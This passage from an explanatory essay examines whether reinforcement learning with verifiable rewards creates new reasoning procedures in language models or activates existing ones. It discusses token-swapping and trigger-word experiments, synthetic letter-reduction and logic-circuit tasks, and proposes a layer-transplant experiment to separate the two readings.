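The 14B adjustment recovered 95% of the gain on MATH-500 and 62% on the AIME. Ouyang and colleagues see this as activating reasoning that the large model already had. However, the small RLVR-trained models could solve nearly as many problems on their own, so the recovered gain may have come at least partly from their ability.

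Ouyang and colleagues also fed 50 of the 32B RLVR-trained model's solutions to its base model, whose top prediction matched the next token 95% of the time. This suggests that few tokens need to change, but their method doesn't test that directly because it adjusts the scores at every position.

The Qwen Pilot Team tested this by swapping individual tokens. On AIME 2024, inserting an average of 38 tokens per solution from an RLVR-trained model raised the 32B base model's score from 8% to about 25%, matching the trained model. Putting 29 base-model tokens into the trained model's solutions lowered its score to 8%. The base model needed 280 inserted tokens to match a stronger RLVR-trained model, which scored 45%.

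Akgül, Kannan and colleagues (2026) report in *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* that replacing 1 to 4% of the base model's tokens with the RLVR-trained model's choices reproduced the trained model's accuracy exactly. This was inevitable because both models always chose their top token and the experimenters replaced every choice that differed, so the output was the trained model's own solution. Their other results are more informative. Random replacements at the same positions didn't help, and an add-on with under 0.5% as many weights as the model matched the trained model's accuracy after learning to copy its predictions on 100 problems.

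A small number of changes can still add a lot of ability if the base model couldn't have found them itself. A better test of whether the ability was already there is to make a change too simple to contain any part of the solution. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, making the 4B base model begin with "Alright" recovered 35% of the RLVR gain on the AIME. Forcing it to write "Wait" at fixed kinds of position cut accuracy from 10.0% to 4.5%. Some of the gain therefore comes from a simple trigger, but most depends on choices that suit the particular problem.

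### Procedures the starting model almost never produced

All these experiments used models that may have been pretrained on many worked solutions, so it's hard to establish that a procedure was absent beforehand. In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) built tasks that let them check this.

In the main task, a small model learned rules for replacing letters with strings and reversing those replacements. Suppose "ae" reduces to "c" and "bc" reduces to "a". The string "bae" then reduces to "bc" and then to "a". The pretraining data contained only single steps like these. The model then had to reduce long strings to one letter within 256 tokens, and RLVR rewarded it only for properly formatted output with the right final letter. Solving the harder problems one step at a time would have exceeded the limit, so the model had to combine steps,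 for example by going directly from "bae" to "a".

The pretrained model solved none of the 32 problems in the two hardest groups, even with 1,024 attempts at each. After RLVR, it could solve problems in these groups within 16 attempts. It first became more reliable at single steps and later began to combine them, reusing combinations it had found before. Training on the model's own correct solutions improved results sooner, but the gains then levelled off and the model produced many more invalid shortcuts.

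Standard RLVR can't learn from a problem that the model never solves. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) identifies this as the reason RLVR rarely extends a model's range. Abdulsalam and colleagues' training set avoided this because 60% of its problems had solutions within the limit. The model could practise on these and then combine what it had learned.

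Pretraining still mattered, since the combined steps emerged reliably only when its data often showed several reductions in a row. The same number of reductions scattered among other steps didn't work as well.

Abdulsalam and colleagues repeated the test with Qwen3-4B on logic circuits, using meaningless symbols for the gates so that the model couldn't rely on knowledge from pretraining. Supervised training taught it to remove one gate at a time. The resulting model solved 39 of 40 circuits that fitted within a 128-token limit, but rarely solved longer ones even in 1,024 attempts. After RLVR it solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 out of 40 at four levels of increasing difficulty, with only 16 attempts at each circuit. A program confirmed that every step in these solutions was valid.

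The model also used one combined step that RLVR had never required, applying it correctly on 7 of 9 circuits. But it never used a differently structured simplification on the 11 circuits where that would have worked. It therefore learned something more general than a list of memorised answers, but still narrow.

These results show that RLVR can build a procedure that the starting model almost never produces. The starting model may still have had the underlying knowledge, since with a longer token limit it could probably have solved many of the circuits one gate at a time. Yue, Venhoff and Ouyang and their colleagues mostly used school and competition mathematics, where pretraining may already have supplied the useful procedures, while Abdulsalam and colleagues used artificial tasks that ruled this out. RLVR could switch on existing procedures where pretraining supplied them, as it apparently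 did in Zhu and colleagues' Qwen3 models, and assemble new ones where it didn't.

### A transplant that would separate the readings

A decisive experiment would need problems that the host never solves in 1,024 attempts and the donor often solves. A model that fails that many times probably has less than a 0.3% chance of success per attempt. The experimenter would graft a block of the donor's layers into the host, give the hybrid 16 attempts at each problem, and check the steps as well as the answers. For comparison, the experimenter would give the ungrafted host a trigger that contains no part of the solution, such as an opening word or a steering vector.

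If the triggered host solved as many of these problems as the hybrid, the transplant probably only switched on an existing ability. If only the hybrid solved them, its new layers probably supplied something the host lacked. The experimenter should also test single steps, because a transplant that raised the success rate on each step from 30% to 70% could produce this second result without adding a new kind of step.

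Abdulsalam and colleagues' circuit models would suit this experiment. The RLVR-trained model comes directly from the starting model, a program can check every step, and the supervised training data contained none of the combined steps under study. Grafting one block at a time from the trained model into the starting model and counting valid combined steps would show whether any block transfers the procedure. If neither opening words nor steering vectors made the starting model produce the same steps, the grafted block would be more than a trigger for an ability the starting model already had.
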